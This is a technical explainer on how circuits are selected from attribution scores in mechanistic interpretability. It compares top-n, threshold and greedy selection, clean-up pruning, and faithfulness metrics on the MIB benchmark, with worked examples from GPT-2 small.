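# How circuits are selected from attribution scores

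## Circuits, attribution scores and the measures of a good circuit

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers look for the part of a network, usually a language model, that produces a particular behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as ending a sentence with the right name. This part, called a circuit, is a small set of the model's components and the connections between them. Finding it lets researchers study a few dozen components instead of the whole model.

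*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) divides finding a circuit into two stages. Scoring gives every component or connection a number for its importance to the behaviour, and selection uses those numbers to choose the circuit. Most research has focused on improving the scores and has used a simple rule for selection.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Each of these components reads its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that total. The input to any component is therefore the sum of the outputs of all the components before it, so a head in layer 2 can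 directly affect a head in layer 9.

The nodes of a model's computation graph are the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the text), the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads from it. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the field's standard test model, which OpenAI built with 12 layers of 12 heads. Nearly all of these edges lead into attention heads, because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it passes on. Counting the edges by destination gives 31,320 into these inputs, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output.

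Other graphs of the same model are possible. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes finer ones, with a node for each neuron or each position in the text. The researcher chooses the graph before any scoring starts.

### A running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks in the field. An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its correct continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next word.

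Hanna and colleagues pair each clean sentence with a corrupted version in which a third name, such as "Sally", replaces the second "John". The corrupted version is still grammatical and still contains both candidate names, but nothing in it indicates which one is the answer. On their sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference falls from 3.80 to 0.03, and an IOI circuit has to explain this gap.

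Wang and colleagues traced such a circuit by hand and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two other classes matter a good deal for selection. Negative name movers reduce the logit of the name they attend to, and so lower the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes. Backup name movers do little until the regular name movers are knocked out, and then copy the name in their place.

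### Activation patching

The direct way to test whether an edge matters is to corrupt it and measure how the model's output changes. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the researcher first runs the model on the corrupted sentence and stores the output of every node. The researcher then runs the model on the clean sentence, but feeds the stored corrupted output of $u$ into $v$ through this edge alone. Everything after $v$ recomputes as normal. If the logit difference drops from 3.8 to 3.1, the edge's effect is 0.7.

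This is called activation patching. Setting the edge to zero, or zero ablation, would be simpler, but the model may never produce that value. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later nodes rely on an activation's average value as a kind of constant.

Exhaustive patching takes a lot of compute because each edge requires its own forward pass. GPT-2 small requires 32,491 passes for a single pair of sentences and about 32 million for a thousand pairs. Larger models have more edges, and each pass takes more compute. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that exhaustive patching took too much compute even on GPT-2 small and ran it only on a smaller model.

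### Estimating all the effects at once

Syed and colleagues replaced the experiment with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies an idea of the researcher Neel Nanda to every edge in the graph. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $s$ is the clean sentence, $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ on that sentence, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. The loss $L$ is lower when the model does better; for IOI it is the negative logit difference. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the input to $v$ rises. The symbol $\top$ indicates a dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products.

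The formula works because the input to $v$ is a sum, so corrupting the edge shifts that input by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the loss with respect to that input predicts how much the loss will change. Scoring every edge in the model takes one forward pass on the corrupted sentence, plus one forward and one backward pass on the clean sentence. The researcher then averages the scores over many sentence pairs.

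Suppose the output of $u$ is one-dimensional and falls from 2 to 0.5 under corruption, and the gradient is −0.4. The score is (0.5 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.6, so corrupting the edge should raise the loss by 0.6, which means lowering the logit difference by 0.6. A positive score therefore marks an edge that helps the model do the task, and a negative score marks one that hurts, such as the direct edges from the negative name movers to the output. The scores are always relative to the chosen corruption. An edge that carries only what the two sentences have in common scores zero, even if the model needs it to write English, because $z'_u - z_u$ is then zero.

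These estimates assume that the loss follows a straight line from the clean value to the corrupted one, but often it doesn't. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between the estimates and real patching (an R² of 0.27). Such errors can change which components are included in a circuit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives an IOI example in which a head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Because the comparison keeps only the top 20 heads, this head is left out when attribution patching is used.

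There is also a failure that has nothing to do with ranking noise. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero, since the score is then small no matter how much the activation matters. The loss may be flat at the clean value and steep a little further on. Hanna and colleagues answer this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a model's output to its inputs:

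$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted sentences, and $z_v$ is the input to node $v$. The expression in the inner brackets is a blend of the two sentences, $k/m$ of the way from corrupted to clean. The model runs on $m$ such blends, and the average of the $m$ gradients replaces the single gradient in EAP. With $m = 1$, the only blend is the clean sentence, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which makes the method five times slower but still takes little compute, and in their tests all values of $m$ above two gave similar circuits.

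It is not obvious why EAP-IG works so well. On all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, its scores correlate above 0.8 with real patching effects, and more strongly than EAP's scores do. But its typical error is not consistently smaller, and EAP is better at reproducing the order of all the edges. EAP-IG has the advantage in roughly the top 50 edges, which are the ones that matter for selection because most of the others are nearly irrelevant.

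### Each edge is scored alone

Both formulas estimate the effect of corrupting one edge while the rest of the model stays intact, but selection keeps a few hundred edges and corrupts more than thirty thousand.

If two edges each carry "Mary" to the output and either one is enough, patching either one alone changes nothing, so both have an effect of zero. A rule that selects edges by these effects drops both, and the circuit fails. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a real case of roughly this kind. Better estimates don't solve this problem, because it occurs even when single-edge effects are measured exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that accurate isolated effects do not imply a faithful circuit.

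### Running a circuit and measuring its faithfulness

To test a circuit, one runs the model on the clean sentence while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. The input to each node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \left[\, i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if edge $e$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. In this formula $z_u$ is the output of $u$ during this very run. It can differ from the output of $u$ in the intact model, because some of the inputs to $u$ may be corrupted as well, and so damage early in the network travels forward even along the edges that the circuit keeps.

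Faithfulness puts the result on a common scale:

$$f = \frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{model}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the task metric, $M(\text{model})$ is its value for the intact model on clean sentences, and $M(\varnothing)$ is its value when every edge is corrupted. With the IOI numbers above, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.25 has a faithfulness of (3.25 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least that level with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

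Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that keeps the name movers and leaves out the negative name movers might reach a logit difference of 5.5, which gives a faithfulness of 1.45. Such a circuit is a poor description of the model because it performs the task better than the model does.

Earlier work judged circuits mostly by their overlap with circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that high overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contains at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit has a faithfulness of zero. Wang and colleagues also wanted a circuit to be complete, meaning that it includes every component of the real mechanism. A high faithfulness score doesn't guarantee this, because a circuit can score close to 1 while missing a helpful component and a harmful one whose effects cancel. Tests for completeness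 exist, but they take a lot of computation and depend on arbitrary choices of what else to ablate.

### CPR, CMD and the MIB benchmark

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on how many edges it may have. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests each method at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. For GPT-2 small, the smallest size allows 32 edges.

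The benchmark has four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which are split into an easy and a challenge set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus one trained to contain a known IOI circuit, against which the circuits found can be checked. Not every pairing of model and task makes sense; GPT-2 small gets 6% of the MCQA questions right, and its results cover only IOI. Every prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions. For IOI circuits, the benchmark uses the same third-name replacement as Hanna and colleagues.

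Plotting faithfulness against $k$, the share of edges in the circuit, gives a curve, and MIB takes two areas from it:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. The benchmark computes these areas by joining the measured points with straight lines and adding up the pieces. CPR measures how well a circuit does the task, while CMD measures how far its behavior is from the model's, so a faithfulness of 1.2 is as bad as 0.8 under CMD.

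Invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose there were only three sizes, and measure the areas from 10% to 100% of the edges:

| Edges kept first | $f$ at 10% | $f$ at 50% | $f$ at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest, helpful or harmful | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Helpful only | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.51 | 0.61 |

The second row scores much better on CPR and much worse on CMD. Both rows end at 1 because a circuit with all the edges is the full model. Real results show the same pattern. For IOI on GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85, which requires faithfulness far above 1 over much of the curve, and a CMD of 0.03. They selected edges by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD.

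EAP-IG did best on average in their comparison of scoring methods, ahead of exact patching of every edge. Exact patching had a slightly better CMD on GPT-2 small for IOI (0.02 against 0.03) but a much worse one on Qwen-2.5 (0.49 against 0.02). This may be partly because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, but they also point to its assumption that edges can be scored one at a time.

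Both areas are computed over a linear size axis, so the stretch from 10% to 100% of the edges makes up nine tenths of the axis, while sizes up to 2%, where researchers look for circuits they can study, make up about a fiftieth. A selection rule could perform much better at 300 edges and barely change either area. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the area under the curve as a description of partial recovery and separately defines circuit size as the first size at which faithfulness reaches a target of 85% or more.

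### What a selection rule has to deliver

A selection rule takes a list of scores and has to return a circuit with few edges and high faithfulness. These goals conflict because larger circuits are generally more faithful but harder to interpret.

The circuit also needs a path from the input to the output, and selecting edges by score doesn't guarantee one. If a node has no selected incoming edge, all of its inputs are corrupted, so including it has no effect. If it has no selected outgoing edge, nothing in the circuit uses its output. In both cases, the edges attached to it are wasted. Mueller and colleagues warn that keeping only the highest-scoring edges often leaves no complete path.

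Neither CPR nor CMD measures whether people can understand a circuit, although Wang and colleagues define circuit analysis as a search for a subgraph that people can understand. Their circuit of 26 heads fits in one diagram. Conmy and colleagues used an automated search to find a 68-edge circuit for completing a range of years, and it also fits in one diagram. But a circuit with one per cent of GPT-2 small's edges has about 325 edges, and graphs whose nodes are individual learned features rather than whole heads can be far larger.

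## Keeping the highest-scoring edges

The simplest selection rule, top-n selection (many papers call it top-k), keeps the edges with the highest scores. Syed and colleagues made it the second step of edge attribution patching, where they keep the $n$ edges whose scores have the largest absolute values. In GPT-2 small, $n = 300$ keeps 300 of the 32,491 edges. The rule works with any list of scores, and Syed and colleagues also applied it to exact patching effects.

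Some evidence suggests that high scores identify the right edges. On IOI, Syed and colleagues found that edges in the hand-made circuit tended to score further from zero than other edges, and only six edges outside that circuit had absolute scores above 0.25. They also tested EAP at every value of $n$, measuring the share of the hand-made circuit it recovered and the share of other edges it included. EAP did better than the automated search of Conmy and colleagues on two of the three tasks.

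That test checks each edge separately, so an edge from the hand-made circuit counts as a success even if it connects to nothing else in the selection. The test therefore could not reveal the main weakness of top-n selection, which is that the selected edges may not form a circuit.

### Setting the cut-off

A researcher can also set a minimum score, rather than a number of edges, and keep every edge that reaches it. Hanna and colleagues describe this older method as the usual practice in activation patching, where an edge joins the circuit if patching it changes the metric by more than a threshold. *IBCircuit* (2026) describes the same rule for nodes scored by attribution patching. Another option is to keep a chosen percentage of the model's edges, as Mueller and colleagues do in MIB.

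For one fixed list of scores, these are the same rule. Write $s_{(n)}$ for the $n$-th highest score and $N$ for the number of edges in the model. A threshold $\lambda$ returns the top $n$ edges whenever

$$s_{(n)} \geq \lambda > s_{(n+1)}$$

and a percentage $p$ returns the top $n$ edges with $n = pN/100$, rounded down. The only exception is a tie. If two edges share the score at the cut-off, a threshold takes both or neither, while top-n selection may have to take one of them arbitrarily.

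The differences appear when the researcher moves to another task or model, because a threshold is in the units of the metric. Hanna and colleagues use logit difference to measure the task of naming a capital's country, and corruption moves GPT-2 small's average from 6.12 to −6.72. For subject–verb agreement they use a difference in probability, which moves only from 0.16 to −0.16. A threshold of 0.1 is less than 1% of the first gap and almost a third of the second, so a threshold that gives a sensible circuit on one task could give an almost empty one on the other. Top-n selection avoids this because multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change their order.

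But a fixed count has the opposite problem, because it sets the size of the circuit before anyone knows how large the mechanism is. If the mechanism uses only 50 edges, keeping 200 adds at least 150 that aren't part of it. A percentage scales the count with the size of the model, even if a larger model doesn't use more edges for the task. Mueller and colleagues use percentages to keep the choice of threshold from affecting their comparison of scoring methods.

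A threshold can also be set relative to the size of the model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the model's five most likely next words. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons meet this threshold, but the size of the circuit can vary from prompt to prompt.

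Keeping the highest-scoring edges ignores their place in the graph, however the researcher sets the cut-off. Structural rules take an edge's place into account. They may, for example, add only edges that attach to the circuit built so far. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) build circuits out of complete paths from input to output because, they say, earlier rules, including top-n selection, often leave disconnected pieces.

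### Eight edges and three routes

A small invented graph shows how this happens. It has five nodes between the input and the output, and all its scores are positive:

| Route | Scores along the route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| input → A → B → output | 1, 5, 6 | 12 |
| input → C → output | 7, 4 | 11 |
| input → D → E → output | 0.5, 8, 0.5 | 9 |

The three highest-scoring edges are D→E (8), input→C (7) and B→output (6). Each lies on a different route, and none of the routes is complete. Node C receives the clean input but has no outgoing edge in the circuit, so it is childless. Node B feeds the output but has no incoming edge in the circuit, so it is parentless. The highest-scoring edge, D→E, touches neither the input nor the output.

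Researchers remove such leftovers by clean-up pruning. They delete every parentless or childless node along with its edges, and repeat until no such nodes remain. The repetition matters when they keep the top four edges, which adds A→B (5). Node B now has a parent, but A doesn't, because input→A scores only 1. Deleting A removes A→B, which leaves B parentless again. Deleting B then removes B→output, and no edges remain.

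The fifth edge, C→output (4), completes the first route:

| Edges requested | Edge added last | What clean-up pruning leaves | Edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B→output | nothing | 0 |
| 4 | A→B | nothing | 0 |
| 5 | C→output | input → C → output | 2 |
| 6 | input→A | the routes through A and C | 5 |
| 7 | input→D or E→output (a tie) | the routes through A and C | 5 |
| 8 | the other of the two | the whole graph | 8 |

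With a budget of three edges, top-n selection returns an empty circuit, although the graph contains a three-edge route with a total score of 12. With a budget of five, it returns only input→C→output, which has a total score of 11. Raising the budget to six adds three edges to the circuit, because the sixth edge, input→A, lets the clean-up keep A→B and B→output, which it had been discarding. Input→A has a low score, but the other two edges are useless without it.

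Clean-up pruning makes the circuit smaller without changing what it does, since parentless and childless nodes had no effect on the output anyway. What remains after the last deletion is the set of selected edges that lie on a complete route, and it has the same faithfulness as the original selection. (This holds when the ablated values come from running the corrupted sentence. If they are averages over a dataset, a node whose inputs are all averages need not produce its own average output.)

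Clean-up pruning is still common, including after selection methods other than top-n. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) builds circuits backward from the output and then removes the disconnected parts.

### Why the weak link is often missing

If input→A→B→output were the only route, with no other inputs to A or B, exact patching would give all three edges the same score, because corrupting input→A would corrupt A completely, which is the same as corrupting A→B. Scores can differ along a route, as the invented scores of 1, 5 and 6 do, because real nodes have many other inputs, and the effect of corrupting a node is divided among them.

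In GPT-2 small, many nodes have far more edges on one side than the other. A head in the last layer can read from 144 earlier nodes through each of its query, key and value inputs, so it has 432 incoming edges, but it has only two outgoing edges, to the last MLP and to the output. If such a head matters, its importance is concentrated in the two outgoing edges and may be spread thinly over hundreds of incoming ones. A cut-off that keeps its edge to the output can easily exclude all its incoming edges. Heads in the first layer have the reverse problem, with three incoming edges and 409 outgoing ones. Top-n selection on a transformer therefore tends to produce parentless nodes late in the network and childless nodes early in it, even when the scores are accurate.

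Errors in the scores make this worse, because one badly underestimated edge can cut off many good ones.

### The subject–verb agreement failure

Hanna and colleagues reported a severe case in 2024. In their subject–verb agreement task, GPT-2 small reads the start of a sentence, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and should give more probability to verbs like "are" than to verbs like "is". The corrupted sentence changes the subject's number, from "keys" to "key". They scored the edges with several methods, selected up to 1,000, and applied clean-up pruning before measuring faithfulness.

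With EAP scores, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared entirely. At 1,000 requested edges a circuit did survive, but it was noticeably smaller than the request:

| Scores | Edges requested | Edges left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1,000 | 807 | 19% |
| EAP-IG | 1,000 | 916 | 8% |
| EAP-IG with KL divergence | 1,000 | 970 | 3% |

The last row uses a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Plain EAP can't use this loss because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean sentence, so every gradient there is zero.

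EAP's circuits remained completely unfaithful until $n = 1{,}000$. Hanna and colleagues attribute this partly to parentless heads and single out one missing edge, from the input embeddings to the first-layer MLP (MLP 0). The other scoring methods gave this edge a high score and avoided this failure.

One edge can matter so much because of MLP 0's position in the network. MLP 0 has only 13 incoming edges, one from the input and one from each head in the first layer, but its output goes to every later layer. If the selection keeps edges out of MLP 0 but none into it, MLP 0 produces what it would have produced for "key", and clean-up pruning deletes MLP 0. Any later head whose only parent was MLP 0 is then deleted too, and the deletions continue up the network as they did from A to B in the invented graph.

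Counting shared edges would not have revealed the problem. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit for this task was far less faithful than the EAP-IG circuit, even though it overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching. Hanna and colleagues think the edge into MLP 0 is the likely reason.

Top-n selection does not explain all of this. Hanna and colleagues built these circuits by greedy selection, working backward from the output, which prevents childless nodes but not parentless ones. They report that a threshold produced the same parentless heads. The scores mattered at least as much as the selection rule, because EAP-IG found a working circuit under the same rule. The failure is also specific to an older scoring method on a small model. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion), the total failure on this task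 seemed to disappear, although they did not test very small circuits on those models.

### Requested size and actual size

A circuit can end up with fewer edges than the researcher asked for. At $n = 1{,}000$ under KL divergence, a comparison of EAP with EAP-IG is between circuits of 807 and 970 edges. At $n = 200$, the EAP circuit is empty, so its score is zero by definition and doesn't show how well 200 connected edges chosen using EAP's attribution scores might do.

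When faithfulness is plotted against the number of edges requested, a flat stretch may mean either that the extra edges don't help or that the clean-up deleted them. In the eight-edge graph, for example, requesting six edges gives the same circuit as requesting seven. A jump may come from adding one low-scoring edge that connects several higher-scoring edges, which the clean-up had deleted from smaller circuits.

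A researcher could raise $n$ until the circuit left after the clean-up reaches the intended size. This makes comparisons fairer, but some sizes can't be matched exactly. The eight-edge graph, for example, yields only circuits of zero, two, five or eight edges. MIB treats each size as an upper limit, so a circuit that shrinks during the clean-up still qualifies, but it leaves some of the allowed edges unused.

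### Selecting nodes instead of edges

The same rules work on nodes. The researcher scores each head or MLP, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and includes their connections. This largely prevents missing links, because in a transformer like GPT-2 small, every node has an edge to every node in later layers and to the output, so selected nodes in different layers are always connected. The disadvantage is that the circuit includes all of each node's edges, useful or not.

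To compare node circuits with edge circuits, Mueller and colleagues count including a node as including all its outgoing edges. If the circuit has only some of a node's neurons, each edge counts in proportion:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$, and $N_C$ is the set in the circuit. A neuron here is a single number in any of the model's internal vectors. A node with 400 outgoing edges and a quarter of its neurons in the circuit counts as 100 edges.

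By this count, a whole first-layer head in GPT-2 small equals 409 edges, more than any of MIB's four smallest limits allows (32 to 324 edges). Mueller and colleagues found that a single component could exceed the limit and leave the circuit empty at several sizes, so they ran the node methods on individual neurons. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 numbers, so one neuron in that head counts as about half an edge.

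Even so, the node methods did badly on IOI in GPT-2 small. NAP, or node attribution patching, is the node version of EAP:

| Method | What it selects | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | edges | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | edges | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| NAP | neurons | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| NAP-IG | neurons | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | edges | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Mueller and colleagues think the node methods do poorly because each node adds so many edges that node circuits can't be as sparse as edge circuits. An edge circuit can keep a name mover's direct connection to the output and drop its other edges.

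An exception is multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, where NAP-IG had the highest CPR of any method tested, 1.87 against 1.05 for EAP-IG. Its CMD was worse (0.33 against 0.14), so the selected neurons did the task well but matched the model poorly.

The choice of neurons may also have hurt the node methods' results. Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from an MLP's final outputs with circuits built from its activations just before the last matrix multiplication. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits built from the inner activations were about 100 times smaller. With RelP, a scoring method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when it computes gradients, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. These neuron counts can't be compared with MIB's edge counts, but they suggest that node selection can produce compact circuits if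 the nodes are well chosen.

Edges were harder to reduce in the same study. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons, which can have up to 500,000 edges among them, and kept the edges with the largest magnitudes. They needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, which is too many for people to look through, though they could perhaps look through 200 neurons.

Node selection also suits researchers who want to change the model afterwards, because a head has its own weights that they can remove or retrain. The connection between two heads has no weights of its own, since it exists only through the running total that all components share. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that uses circuits for pruning, editing and fine-tuning, and stores scores by node or by neuron.

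### Why top-n selection is still in use

Researchers have known about the missing paths for years and still use these rules. Arora and colleagues use all of them in one paper: the $k$ highest-scoring nodes when they compare kinds of neurons, a percentage of the edges when they compare edge scores, and a threshold for the question about Dallas. Mueller and colleagues, despite their own warning, use top-n selection "for simplicity" for almost every method in MIB. (The accounts differ here. Nikankin and colleagues, who built on MIB's code, describe its baseline as greedy selection, so it is worth checking which rule produced a given baseline number.)

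Keeping the highest-scoring edges is appealing partly because it is fast. One sort gives the circuits for every size, each contained in the next, which is convenient for a benchmark that tests ten sizes on many combinations of model and task. Speed is a strong reason to prefer this method to integer programming, which Nikankin and colleagues found scales poorly as the number of edges grows, but a weaker reason to prefer it to greedy selection, which is also fast. Hanna and colleagues report that measuring faithfulness was the slowest step in their experiments on larger models, so a faster selection rule would have saved them little time.

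Simplicity probably matters more. Two groups that use the same scores and the same $n$ will get the same circuit, apart from ties, and they have no search direction or solver settings to report. Top-n selection also makes it easier to see when the scores are bad. If 200 selected edges form no connected circuit at all, either something is wrong with the scores or the budget is too small. A rule that always returns a connected circuit would return one even from bad scores, so the researcher could miss the problem.

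The rule also adds few assumptions. It requires scores to be comparable across the whole graph, but not that they add up along a path or that a high total means a good circuit. One method in MIB, information flow routes, doesn't produce comparable scores. It scores an edge by how similar the source's output is to the target's input, then scales the scores so that the edges into each node add up to 1. The main input of an irrelevant node can then outscore every input of an important node whose inputs are more evenly balanced. Mueller and colleagues had to use greedy selection for this method, and they say it was the only method that needed it in practice.

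Hanna and colleagues instead chose greedy selection because it gave more faithful circuits than top-n. The two groups may have been judging circuits of different sizes. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits with 1–2% of the edges, where a missing edge can delete much of the selection. If Mueller and colleagues relied on CPR and CMD, their judgement rests mostly on circuits with more than 10% of the edges. A GPT-2 small circuit of that size has over 3,000 edges, and a selected node is much less likely to be left with no incoming or no outgoing edges.

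## Building a connected circuit edge by edge or path by path

Top-n selection often spends part of its budget on edges that connect to nothing. Greedy selection reduces this waste by growing the circuit from one end of the graph and adding only edges that attach to it. Hanna and colleagues give this procedure for any list of edge scores:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node.
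2. List every edge that leads into a node of the circuit and isn't yet part of it.
3. Add the listed edge with the highest absolute score.
4. If the node at the start of that edge is new to the circuit, add it too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the circuit has $n$ edges.

In GPT-2 small, the procedure first chooses among the 157 edges into the output. If the chosen edge comes from a head in the last layer, that head joins the circuit and its 432 incoming edges become candidates, so the second choice is among 588 edges. If a program keeps the candidates in a sorted queue, the whole procedure takes about as long as sorting all the scores.

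Hanna and colleagues compare greedy selection to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The resemblance is loose, because greedy selection ranks its options by the score of the next edge alone rather than by the length of the whole route so far, as Dijkstra's algorithm does.

A node can join the circuit only through an edge from it to a node already in the circuit, so every node has a path to the output and none is childless. But the procedure does not require a node to have an incoming edge. A last-layer head may join at the first step and never gain an incoming edge, because all 432 of its possible incoming edges score lower than the candidates elsewhere. Researchers therefore still have to run clean-up pruning afterwards to deal with parentless nodes like this one.

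The same procedure can start from the input and add edges that lead out of the circuit. Every node then has a path from the input, so none are parentless, though some may be childless. Hanna and colleagues mention this forward search but don't describe any experiments with it. It tends to leave childless heads early in the network, whereas the backward search tends to leave parentless heads late in the network.

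A forward search might not have prevented the subject–verb agreement failure. With the same EAP scores, it might have added the missing edge into MLP 0 very late, and it could not have added any edges out of MLP 0 to the circuit until then.

### Both directions on the eight-edge graph

In the invented graph from the previous section, the scores are 1, 5 and 6 on the route through A and B, 7 and 4 through C, and 0.5, 8 and 0.5 through D and E. Greedy selection adds the first five edges in this order:

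| Step | Backward from the output | Forward from the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B→output (6) | input→C (7) |
| 2 | A→B (5) | C→output (4) |
| 3 | C→output (4) | input→A (1) |
| 4 | input→C (7) | A→B (5) |
| 5 | input→A (1) | B→output (6) |

After clean-up pruning, the remaining edges have these total scores:

| Edge budget | Top-n | Greedy, backward | Greedy, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
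| 4 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 23 | 23 |

Both directions do at least as well as top-n selection at every budget in the table, but the backward search still returns nothing when the budget is three edges. After two steps it has A→B and B→output. Adding input→A would complete a route with a total score of 12, but that edge scores only 1, so the search instead adds C→output, which scores 4 and starts a second route. This uses up the budget before either route reaches the input.

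The forward search avoids this because the strongest edge out of the input happens to begin a short route. It also misses the total of 12, because after completing the route through C it adds input→A as its third edge, which is useless without the two edges that follow it.

A strong edge can waste more of the budget if another edge on its route is weak. Suppose E→output scored 4.5 instead of 0.5. The backward search would add B→output and A→B as before, then E→output and D→E, which scores 8. But input→D scores only 0.5, so this route also lacks its first edge. The search would need six edges instead of four to complete a route.

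Weak edges cause the opposite problem. D→E is the highest-scoring edge in the graph, but neither search reaches it in the first five steps, because the edges on both sides of it score only 0.5. This does little harm here, but both searches would take the same first five steps even if D→E scored 80, because scores beyond the next edge don't affect the choice. Avoiding this requires comparing whole circuits, which Hanna and colleagues think is probably NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known to solve every case.

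### Edges between token positions

In the graphs so far, each node stands for a component at every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, so an edge is in the circuit for all tokens or for none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) splits each node into one copy per token.

They give two reasons. An edge that helps at one token and hurts at another can have a combined score near zero, even if it matters a lot at both. And an edge with a small effect at every token can outrank an edge with a large effect at a single token. To see how often scores cancel, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small for IOI twice, once letting scores at different tokens cancel and once not. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, while lists made in the same way from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%. In a similar test of adding up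 small scores, the two lists differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for different samples.

The split graph needs a new kind of edge, because information has to get from one token to another and only attention heads can move it. Each copy of a head therefore has edges from the copies of the same head at earlier tokens. To score such an edge, Haklay and colleagues replace one query, key or value with its corrupted version and recompute the head's output at the token in question. The score is

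$$(z^*_{h_t} - z_{h_t})^\top \, \nabla_{z_{h_t}} M(x)$$

where $z_{h_t}$ is the clean output of head $h$ at token $t$, $z^*_{h_t}$ is its output after the replacement, and $M$ is the task metric. The head's own computation is exact here, and the straight-line estimate covers only what happens after it. A positive score means that corrupting the edge improves performance, the reverse of the earlier convention, but this doesn't affect the selection because it uses absolute values.

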